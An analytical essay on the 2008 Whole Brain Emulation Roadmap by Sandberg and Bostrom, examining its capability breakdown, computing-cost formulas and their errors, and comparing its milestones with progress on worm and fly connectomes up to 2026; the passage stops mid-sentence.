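# The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap as a Forecasting Method

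## What the report is and how it broke the problem into parts

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain after death, slice it very thinly, image the slices under an electron microscope, turn the images into a computer model and run the model. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In a 2008 technical report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute tried to work out what it would take.

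One way to forecast when a technology will arrive is to ask experts for a date. Their answers vary, and they mostly leave their reasons unstated. If one expert says 2040 and another says 2140, they may disagree about neuroscience, computers, or funding. Extending a trend line makes the reasoning easier to see. A forecaster plots computing power per dollar and finds the year when the line crosses some estimate of what emulating a brain requires. But this method covers only computing, and an emulation also needs data about the brain.

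Sandberg and Bostrom listed what would have to become technically possible before a brain could be emulated. They extrapolated a trend only for hardware, where there was one to extend, and used it to calculate the earliest year in which a given budget would buy enough computing. That year is a lower bound, not a prediction of when an emulation will exist. They thought this method suited emulation better than artificial intelligence, because emulation has a fairly well-defined goal, whereas they saw no clear way to measure how far AI still had to go.

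### The workshop and the standard of evidence

The report began as a whitepaper that Sandberg and Bostrom circulated to invited experts, who met in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The event page, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), lists the guests' fields as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology; Sandberg and Bostrom add nanotechnology. The meeting deliberately left out ethics, personal identity and social consequences. The final report combines the whitepaper with additions that participants suggested before, during and after the meeting. Carboncopies, a foundation where a group is working on an update, describes it a little differently, as a compilation of articles by the participants, edited by Sandberg and Bostrom.

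Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, and several of them already had a stake in the idea. Ralph Merkle had published a technical report on analysing a whole brain in 1989, Robin Hanson had written on the economics of copyable minds in 1994, and Eugene Leitl had sketched a scanning scheme in 1995. Kenneth Hayworth was developing one of the slicing machines that the report assesses. When the report came out, Hanson called it a "major milestone" on the blog Overcoming Bias and described emulation as the most likely route to artificial intelligence. This doesn't make their technical judgements wrong, but a sceptical neuroscientist would have wanted a few more sceptics from the field among the participants.

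To guard against wishful thinking, the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap adopted a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. In *Falsifiable design*, a 2007 post on the blog Unenumerated, Szabo started from patent law, which requires a description good enough for another engineer to build the invention. Nobody can meet that requirement for a technology decades away, so Szabo relaxed it to a description good enough to start a research project. This project would consist of a series of experiments that lead to a working device if they succeed and, if they fail, show that the device as proposed probably cannot work. The designer has to map the uncertainties as well as describe the design. Szabo dismissed untestable designs as "entertaining science fiction", with exceptions for fields where proof can replace experiments, such as computer science.

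Sandberg and Bostrom meet part of this standard by listing their main uncertainties and proposing tests for some of them. To test whether researchers can infer what a neuron does from electron microscope images, they suggest imaging a neural system whose function is already known and checking whether any method of interpretation recovers that function. This is close to what Szabo wanted, but they are vaguer about what result would count as failure. They also rate how likely it is that an emulation would need to include each of thirteen possible complications, such as undiscovered neurotransmitters and quantum computation. They give these ratings only in words, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", whereas Szabo had asked for uncertainties that evaluators could turn into probabilities.

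### What counts as success, and at what level of detail

In the report, an emulation copies a system's internal causal workings, while a simulation reproduces only some of its properties. A footnote defines both terms formally for a system whose state x(t) changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

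A brain model probably cannot pass the strict version of this test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences at the start grow over time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker version, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

The Roadmap grades success from 1a to 6c. Criterion 1a is a parts list of the brain, 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan, and 2 is a database that combines them. At criterion 3, the model produces basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. At criterion 4, it shows the full human range of behaviour and learning. At criterion 5, its activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and it has most of that brain's memories and skills. Criterion 6a is filling a social role, such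 as doing a job, 6b is having conscious experience, and 6c is being a continuation of the original person. The analysis concentrates on criteria 1 to 5.

How much of the brain's detail the model must include is a separate question. John Fiala introduced a hierarchy of levels of detail at the workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it into eleven levels.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
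| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as connected modules |
| 3. Analog network population | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual firing and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Level 4 plus ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
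| 6. Metabolome | Level 5 plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7. Proteome | Level 6 plus protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Level 7 plus how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Level 8 plus where they sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

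The computing power required rises steeply down the table, while the understanding required falls. Scientists understand basic molecular mechanics well, but not what a brain region computes.

Level 4 treats a neuron as a unit that adds up incoming signals and fires a spike when the total is high enough. The model tracks when each neuron fires and how each synapse, the junction between two neurons, strengthens or weakens with use. It mostly ignores the neuron's shape, which may leave out something important, because the branches that receive signals (dendrites) can combine them nonlinearly, so that parts of one neuron act like small networks.

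Level 5 restores the shape of each neuron. The modeller divides the neuron into compartments short enough that the voltage inside each is nearly uniform, then treats each compartment as an electrical circuit, with the membrane as a capacitor and the ion channels as variable resistors. A computer solves the resulting equations step by step. With around 10,000 compartments for each of 10¹¹ neurons, a model of a human brain needs about 10¹⁵ compartments.

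Level 6 adds on the order of a hundred chemical substances to every compartment. Chemical processes inside neurons take from under a millisecond to weeks, and some of the substances can change how a whole network fires. About 200 chemical species take part in the synaptic changes that underlie learning, though many may be redundant.

In an informal poll on the resolution emulation would require, workshop participants appeared to agree on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, even if a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The consensus for scanning was a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres and the necks of synaptic spines are around 50 nanometres across or less. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4,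 but expected a full account to take level 6 or finer.

The poll is decent evidence of what people who had thought about the problem considered worth analysing, which is how Sandberg and Bostrom used it. It is weak evidence of what emulating a brain requires, because the group was small and invited, nobody gave probabilities, and there was no record of how accurate their earlier judgements had been. The report also doesn't state how many people answered. The consensus was loose, since by Sandberg and Bostrom's own estimates level 6 takes ten million times the processing speed of level 4, which puts the calculated dates for the two levels decades apart.

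### The assumptions, and two early critics

The roadmap rests on assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom state openly. A computer must be able to compute brain activity, or any uncomputable part must make no difference to behaviour. The brain's parts and their local interactions must be enough to emulate it, without a theory of the whole. Scientists must be able to understand those parts well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the model. Emulating the brain and some of the body must be enough to produce accurate behaviour. Physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, is convenient but not required. Only criterion 6b needs the further claim that different physical systems can have the same mental states.

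The most important assumption is scale separation, without which emulation is infeasible. It means that below some size, a simpler model can replace fine detail without changing what the brain does. Computers have scale separation, so software can emulate an old games console by copying its bits and logic without modelling the electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. In the brain, the cut-off might be at the synapse, with a simple rule replacing the chemistry, or at chemical concentrations, with averages replacing individual molecules.

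Sandberg and Bostrom expect the answer to come mostly from computational neuroscience and trial and error, with researchers emulating small pieces of nervous system at several resolutions and comparing each emulation with the real thing. A success would show that scale separation holds for that piece, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the cut-off might lie one level down or the measurements might have been poor. A determined optimist could therefore try several finer levels before giving up.

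Doug Clow, an early critic, expected that retreat to be necessary. In a guest blog post, *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, Clow guessed that emulation would take at least level 8, because a protein's shape determines what it does, and gave the example of prion disease, in which brain proteins switch to a harmful shape. Yet Clow went on to suggest that a model might represent each such protein by a location and a single bit, normal or diseased, which is an example of scale separation. A commenter on the post granted that protein states matter and raised the more general question of whether a model that groups neurons into types can ignore some of that variation and still predict how brains differ.

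In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Corry Shores (2011) challenged the report's assumptions about parts and computation, arguing that if the brain works as one highly cooperative system, engineers may need to understand its higher levels before they can program the lower ones. Sandberg and Bostrom had already accepted that emulation needs some functional understanding, to know which data matter and to test the result, but they expected the large-scale behaviour to emerge from correct parts even if no one understood it.

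Shores also doubted that a digital machine can stand in for an analog brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that it can, because the brain is noisy. Storing a continuous quantity in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or roughly six decibels per bit, so a modest number of bits makes the rounding error smaller than the noise from unreliable synapses and heat. Shores's answer, an "argument for noise," is that analog noise helps neural networks learn because being slightly wrong lets them explore new configurations. That is a good reason to add noise to an emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom already proposed doing with a random number generator, but it doesn't show that differences far below the noise change anything.

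Shores's stronger objection concerns the kind of noise. If neural noise is "wild", with rare extreme events that have lasting effects, an ordinary random number generator may not match it, and a copy might diverge far from the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that the noise's spectrum and power may matter. Their definition permits the divergence, provided the original could have changed in the same way under the same noise. They had set aside the question of whether the result would still be the same person (criterion 6c).

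### Three capabilities and their parts

The main work of the roadmap is a breakdown of emulation into three capabilities, with twenty sub-capabilities beneath them.

| Capability | Part | Sub-capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Preparation | Fixing the tissue; handling it physically |
| Scanning | Imaging | Volume; resolution; functional information |
| Translation | Image processing | Correcting distortion; filling in missing data; removing noise; tracing structures |
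| Translation | Scan interpretation | Identifying cell types; identifying synapses; estimating parameters; building the database |
| Translation | Software model | Mathematical model; efficient implementation |
| Simulation | Running the emulation | Storage; bandwidth; processor power; simulated body; simulated environment |

Synapse identification shows why the breakdown is useful. Technicians first fix the tissue and stain it with heavy metals so that membranes show up. A machine cuts sections 50 nanometres thick or less, and an electron microscope images them. A person or a program then traces the membranes to see which fibre belongs to which neuron. In 2008 people did this largely by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre, and a human brain has about 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres.

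Synapses are fairly easy to recognise by the small sacs of neurotransmitter beside a dark patch on the sending side, the dark material in the gap, and another dark patch on the receiving side. Synapses with a thick patch on the receiving side usually excite their target, and those with a thin patch usually inhibit it.

An image can show that a synapse exists, what it connects and roughly whether it excites or inhibits its target, but its strength is harder to determine. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor (AMPA) in the membrane. They stay inactive until stimulation activates them, yet they look the same as active synapses in electron microscope images. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that scanning would probably have to detect the receptor as well. They suggest array tomography, in which researchers label thin sections with fluorescent antibodies, image them,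 wash them, repeat the process with different labels, and finally put them under an electron microscope. Without the strength, a synapse's database entry can't become a working part of a model. A forecast that treated "mapping synapses" as one problem would miss that measuring their strength is harder than locating them and needs different instruments. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating such parameters the hardest and least understood issue in interpreting scans.

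Clow thought the project would fail earlier, at scanning, which seemed hard "to the point of impossibility". Clow argued that a knife smashes the tissue it cuts, so exposing every synapse would destroy at least half of what one hoped to see. The methods in the report largely avoid this. Some microscopes image the face of a tissue block before shaving off the top layer, so the cut destroys only tissue already recorded. Hayworth's machine instead collects sections about 40 nanometres thick on a long tape for later imaging. Some tissue is still lost where one block meets the next, in gaps up to 5 micrometres wide with one instrument, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this may be the major source of lost data.

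Speed was the stronger reason for pessimism. By the report's figures, the block-shaving microscopes of 2008 would have taken about 2,000 years to image ten cubic millimetres. To prepare a whole human brain for imaging, 1,000 slicing machines running at ten times the 2008 speed would need three and a half years to cut it up. Imaging the slices in under four years would then take 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each.

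### Milestones, money and the order of arrival

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the route to whole brain emulation into two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods on small pieces of tissue and determine what level of detail is necessary. The second begins once an automated pipeline can turn a tissue sample into a working model of it with little human help, and consists mostly of scaling up.

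The roadmap lists fifteen milestones. The early ones include ground truth models (systems whose workings are known well enough to check a scan against), a decision on the right level of detail, a full simulation of one cell, and a simulated body good enough to "fool" a real animal connected to it. The next are a demonstration that scans reveal function, a complete inventory of some nervous system, and the automated pipeline. Partial emulations follow, such as one of a retina, and then emulations of whole animals: a simple organism such as the roundworm *C. elegans* with its 302 neurons, an insect or snail, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human.

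Some milestones come with a concrete test. For example, researchers could train a snail before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers the training. Anyone can check whether a milestone has been reached, but because none has a date, the list alone can't show that the field is behind schedule.

Sandberg and Bostrom sort the sub-capabilities by who has a motive to develop them. Computers, physics engines and virtual environments have commercial markets and will improve whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Exponential curves were available for this part of the problem. Microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets, which are smaller and less steady. A few tasks have hardly any customers besides emulation itself: handling huge numbers of tissue blocks, scanning very large volumes, reading function from images, and automatically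 identifying cells, synapses and parameters. These are the hardest to forecast, because few people work on them and there is no market to sustain a trend. One well-funded project could change the pace completely, but such a project might not appear for decades.

The order in which the capabilities arrive matters as much as the speed. Sandberg and Bostrom think scanning, interpretation and simulation are unlikely to mature at the same time. If computing power comes last, the methods will already work on small brains, and emulations of increasingly complex animals will appear as hardware improves, giving society years of warning. If image interpretation or neural modelling comes last, fast computers and good scanners will already exist when someone solves the remaining problem, and the field could move quickly from simple organisms to people, perhaps through a fairly small project. If scanning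 comes last, a breakthrough in resolution could also take society by surprise, but if the limit is a shortage of scanning machines, the pace would depend on whoever was paying for them.

The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap does not quite settle which requirement would be met last. Its closing discussion names computing power, together with funding for large scanning and processing facilities, as the most likely constraints on emulation. In that scenario, there would be plenty of warning before emulation arrived. But if the hardest and least understood problem really is estimating parameters from images, the scenario with little warning deserves at least as much attention.

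## How computing trends became earliest dates, and how those dates have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second emulating a human brain would require at each level of detail, then projected how many a fixed budwould buy in future years. The earliest date for each level was the year when that budget would first buy enough. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) credits this method to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had attended the workshop.

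Suppose a budget buys F₀ FLOPS in year t₀, the emulation needs F FLOPS, and the computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every D years. The earliest date is then

t = t₀ + D × log₁₀(F / F₀)

D is the decade time. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only D years. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore wrote that exact numbers were unnecessary, since another order of magnitude adds only about five years. An error in D matters more, because the formula multiplies it by the number of orders of magnitude still to go. For a $1 million computer in 2007 and a level 5 (electrophysiology) model, almost ten orders of magnitude remained, so each year added to D delays the date by almost ten years.

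The date is for emulating one brain in real time. As Sandberg points out, a project that accepts a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power. Running the emulation a hundred times slower would bring the date forward by as long as it takes computing power to grow a hundredfold.

### The two price trends

The first trend covers commodity computers, meaning ordinary machines sold off the shelf. Sandberg and Bostrom took John McCallum's records of processor speeds and prices, adjusted them to 2007 dollars, and found that the instructions per second a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years. A brain model mostly does arithmetic on continuous quantities, so they converted instructions to floating-point operations, which had grown slightly more slowly. The result was

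MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

This amounts to a decade time of 6.4 years. The roadmap also gives a direct measure of floating-point speed per dollar, with a decade time of 7.7 years, but fewer computers had been tested that way and the data were noisier.

The second trend comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a huge system of linear equations. Between 1993 and 2008 these speeds grew tenfold every 3.7 years. The list has no prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom calibrated the trend on one machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which reached 1.026 petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOPS) and cost about $100 million:

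MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

This is the weakest step in the calculation. The 3.7-year figure describes growth in speed, but the formula uses it for growth in speed per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom thought supercomputers had improved so fast partly because each new one contained more processors, and more processors usually cost more.

### A worked example, and a column with the wrong heading

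The report's table of processing demands lists 10¹⁸ FLOPS for Level 4, the spiking neural network. On a budget of $1 million, that requires a million MFLOPS per dollar. The commodity formula starts at 2.33 MFLOPS per dollar in 2007, which is log₁₀(1,000,000/2.33) = 5.63 orders of magnitude too low. At 6.36 years per order of magnitude, the increase takes 35.8 years, which gives 2042, the date in the table.

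The supercomputer formula gives 10.26 for 2008, which is 4.99 orders of magnitude short of the target. At 3.7 years per order of magnitude, closing that gap would take 18.5 years, until 2026, but the table lists 2019.

The other rows are also off by 7.4 years, which is the time the trend takes to make two tenfold gains, equivalent to a factor of 100 in the budget. The supercomputer column is headed $1 million, but all its dates fit a machine costing about $100 million, the price of Roadrunner.

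| Level | FLOPS needed, as printed | Commodity, $1 million, as printed | Supercomputer, as printed | Supercomputer formula at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The slip also affects a note under the table, where Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. That would be right if the column started from $1 million, but it starts from $100 million, so the deduction should be 3.7 years. The note implies that a billion-dollar project could buy the computing for level 5 in 2022, while the formula gives 2030.

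The requirements also contain errors. The level 4 row gives 10¹⁸ FLOPS, but its 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 time steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹. Correcting this moves the commodity date to 2049 and the $1 million supercomputer date to 2030. For level 5, the table gets 10²² by multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations and 10,000 time steps, but it also labels the 1,000 operations as "per ms". If that label is right, the answer is 10²¹. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for a very similar model, apparently because it multiplies compartments by operations but leaves out the number of time steps per second. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their counts were "quite debatable".

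Even so, the date depends more on the level of emulation than on any plausible budget. Going from level 4 to level 6 adds 45 years on the commodity trend and 25 on the supercomputer trend, while spending a thousand times as much saves 19 and 11 years, respectively. Which level is needed is an open question in neuroscience, and the workshop's informal consensus covered this whole range.

The single years in the table also don't show how uncertain the trends were. The commodity formula uses 5.6 years, but Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7. Using the ends of that range instead gives 2045 and 2102 as the dates for level 5 at $1 million.

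### Supercomputers fell far behind the formula

For 2026, the supercomputer formula implies that $100 million buys about 75 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOPS). The fastest machine on the November 2026 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that all 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflops. The formula's figure for one $100 million computer is almost four times that total, so we can tell it is too high without knowing what the machines cost.

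Prices are still hard to find. One of the few public figures is a $1 billion deal between the chipmaker AMD and the US Department of Energy for two machines (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The first machine, Lux, entered the November list in 14th place, so it reached no more than the 0.34 exaflops of the machine in 12th. The formula would give 750 exaflops for $1 billion.

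Sandberg and Bostrom also fitted a trend to the slowest machine on the list, which they thought would cost around $10 million. They projected that its performance would grow tenfold every 3.9 years, from 9 teraflops (9 × 10¹² FLOPS) in 2008 to about 350 petaflops in 2026. The actual figure for 500th place is 2.857 petaflops, about 120 times less. Tenfold growth took a little over seven years. At the top of the list it took about five and a half years, without adjusting for any rise in the price of a leading machine.

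Level 4 looks better if price is ignored. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists five machines that reach the 10¹⁸ FLOPS the table requires. However, they do so on Linpack, a benchmark that produces high speeds because the processors spend little time waiting for data. The TOP500 organisers also run HPCG, a benchmark that fetches data from memory more like many scientific programs do. LineShine leads on HPCG too, but at 22 petaflops, one per cent of its Linpack speed. An emulation in which each neuron signals to thousands of others would probably behave more like HPCG, and by that measure the best machine in the world is still about 45 times too slow for level 4.

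Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem. In their data, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access speed took almost 19 years to improve as much. They suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones, but they didn't account for access speed in the dates.

Growth in the TOP500's total performance has since slowed to 4.4 per cent in the six months to November 2026. Only 27 of the 500 systems on that month's list were new, the fewest in its history. 翁 reports the organisers' explanation that new hardware is going into AI clusters instead. The TOP500 has therefore become a poor guide to how much computing the world is buying, and data on AI chips are a better one.

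### Graphics chips and numerical precision

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many calculations at once. They were first sold for video games and now do most of the computation in AI training. In a footnote to their conclusions, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate over whether consumer GPUs already delivered a GFLOPS (a billion FLOPS) for about 20 cents. They wrote that if emulations could run on such chips, the gain could be several orders of magnitude.

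The footnote's price was too optimistic, but it was right that GPUs gave far more computing per dollar than the commodity formula implied. In Steven Ponce's chart of GPU prices collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, the best card of 2008 gave about 0.5 GFLOPS per dollar, or $2 per GFLOPS. That was about 150 times what the commodity formula gives for that year. In 2022 the best card gave more than 50 GFLOPS per dollar, while the formula gives 0.5. GPUs stayed about a hundred times ahead of the commodity line for fourteen years. The line's slope was roughly right, but its starting point was too low because Sandberg and Bostrom had drawn it through ordinary processors.

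Other measurements give a similar slope. Epoch AI found decade times of 8.2 years for GPUs in general and 6.9 for those used in machine learning. Both are longer than the 6.4 years in the commodity formula, far longer than 3.7 years, and fairly close to the 7.7 years that Sandberg and Bostrom had measured directly and set aside.

AI chips have improved faster in the last few years. According to a later analysis by Epoch AI, the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, a rate that gives a tenfold increase every 5.8 years. By the end of 2025, that dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so this is about 88 GFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. For the start of 2026, the cautious commodity formula gives 2.3 GFLOPS per dollar and the optimistic supercomputer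 formula gives 750. On this comparison, the actual figure is about 40 times the commodity estimate and less than an eighth of the supercomputer estimate.

The comparison favors the chips in some ways, because the 88 GFLOPS is a peak from specification sheets and the price excludes the server. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) also uses theoretical peaks and excludes electricity and cooling. Adjusting for inflation, however, would raise the figure by about half, because the original formulas use 2007 dollars.

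Precision makes a bigger difference. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, whereas 16-bit numbers carry about three. Chip designers can fit far more low-precision arithmetic onto a chip, and AI training tolerates the lower precision. Some supercomputers also run much faster at lower precision. El Capitan, second on the list, reaches 1.8 exaflops on Linpack and 16.7 on a benchmark that allows mixed precision. LineShine, which has no special hardware for low precision, gains only a factor of 3.6. If an emulation needed 64-bit arithmetic throughout, AI chips would lose most of their advantage.

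An emulation probably doesn't need high precision for most of its arithmetic. The brain is noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom allotted one byte to each state variable at level 5, enough for 256 different values. But updating a voltage in one byte is harder than storing it, because small changes can be lost to rounding. Suppose the 256 values cover a range of 120 millivolts, so that neighbouring values are about half a millivolt apart. A level 5 model takes 10,000 steps a second, and any voltage that changes by less than about a quarter of a millivolt per step gets rounded back to where it was, so a slow drift towards the firing threshold never happens. Programmers can avoid this by keeping running totals in higher precision and doing the rest of the arithmetic in lower precision, or by rounding at random. Much of the gain from GPUs should therefore be available to an emulation, though perhaps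 not all of it.

### Memory

The storage table gives 2019 as the earliest date for both level 4 and level 5 on a budget of $1 million. Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes (10¹⁵ connections at eight bytes each), and level 5 needs 10,000 (10¹⁶ state variables at one byte each). Buying that much working memory for $1 million would have required a price of 10 to 12.5 cents per gigabyte. Memory cost a few dollars per gigabyte in 2019, so the projection was wrong by a factor of more than ten.

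This error has little effect on the forecast, because processing costs so much more than memory. Even at $10 per gigabyte, the memory for level 5 would cost $100 million, while the processors would cost about $114 billion at the end-2025 price of 88 GFLOPS per dollar. Sandberg expected storage to be ready many years before processing at any given level of detail, and that still looks right.

### Human emulation "before mid-century"

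Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion was that emulating a human brain "should be possible before mid-century" if level 5 is detailed enough. The table below gives the earliest dates for level 5, using the printed requirement of 10²² FLOPS. The first two rows use the 2008 formulas. The last two start from Epoch AI's price for 16-bit computing at the end of 2025 and extend it, one at the recent rate and the other at the slower long-run rate for GPUs.

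| Trend | $1 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 commodity formula | 2068 | 2055 | 2049 |
| 2008 supercomputer formula | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
| AI chips, tenfold every 5.8 years | 2055 | 2043 | 2037 |
| AI chips, tenfold every 8.2 years | 2067 | 2050 | 2042 |

Correcting the column heading doesn't change the conclusion, since the supercomputer formula gives 2041 even for $1 million. But the conclusion depended heavily on that formula, because on the commodity trend only the billion-dollar project meets the 2050 date, with a year to spare. Now that the supercomputer trend has failed, a $1 million emulation at level 5 before 2050 looks unlikely. A billion-dollar project still meets that date on either of the newer trends, and a $100 million project does on the faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to be a major research undertaking, so these larger budgets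 are the fairer test of their conclusion, which holds because of the GPUs in the footnote.

The margin isn't large. If the emulation used only a tenth of the chips' peak speed, which is plausible given the benchmark results above, every date in the last two rows would be six to eight years later. If the emulation needed level 6, the billion-dollar dates would become 2055 and 2067.

The method also leaves out the cost of electricity. LineShine draws 42 megawatts and performs about 52 GFLOPS per watt. At that efficiency, a level 5 emulation in 64-bit arithmetic would draw about 190 gigawatts. Lower precision would require much less power, but a project that could afford the machine might still be unable to run it.

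翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips already deployed worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, widely used GPUs that each perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Their combined peak is roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOPS, enough for about one human brain at level 5. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so the chips for a mouse brain would cost something like $114 million at the end-2025 price, which a large research project could afford.

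## How laboratory progress by 2026 compares with the milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom give dates only for computing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rest of the field animal by animal in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, using the 2008 distinction between emulation and simulation. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their coauthor Philip Shiu built the fly brain model described below and owns shares in Eon Systems, which claimed in 2026 to have emulated a fly. The team discloses this in its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

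The table combines their figures with fly and fish maps released in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Furthest criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Whole nervous system, several animals | About 150 | 1b; 2 for wiring only |
| Adult fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole nervous system, both sexes | Cells in the top third of the brain | 1b; 2 for wiring only |
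| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain, in draft | 70,000 to 80,000 | 1b, in draft |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | None |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Small clinical samples | None |

The last column involves some judgement. A map of every neuron and synapse is a complete scan (criterion 1b), but it is a full brain database (criterion 2) only if each entry holds the data needed for a model. For the worm, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted the electrical properties of the cells and synapses as well as the connections. Nobody has all of this for any animal, and no model has met criterion 3, the first that requires a working emulation.

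### The worm

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no "obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today." The worm C. elegans looked like the easiest case because biologists had published its wiring in 1986 and a model of 300 neurons runs on an ordinary computer. Their judgement was correct in the literal sense that people did attempt it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body without feedback from it.

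The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into small compartments, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body that senses its surroundings. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. But its builders could check only five neurons against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. A model fitted this way can reproduce the activity even if its underlying mechanisms differ from the worm's.

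The wiring diagram leaves out much of what a modeller needs. Most of the worm's neurons probably send graded signals instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Neurons can also signal to cells they have no synapse with by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

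Recordings could fill some of the gaps, but the worm bends constantly, which makes its neurons hard to track. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. One of the larger datasets covers about 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two readings a second. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, based on how the errors shrank with more data.

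Sandberg and Bostrom knew about part of this problem. They noted that electrophysiological data on the worm were missing, probably because its neurons are small, and suggested snails or fruit flies as better targets. Their phrase "no obstacles" was a poor summary of their own analysis, but their advice about flies was good.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, which maps a male's brain and nerve cord together. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can now follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles. This map is the closest thing yet to a parts list (criterion 1a). Januszewski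 and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it has 125 million synaptic connections, and the 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, sorts its 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types.

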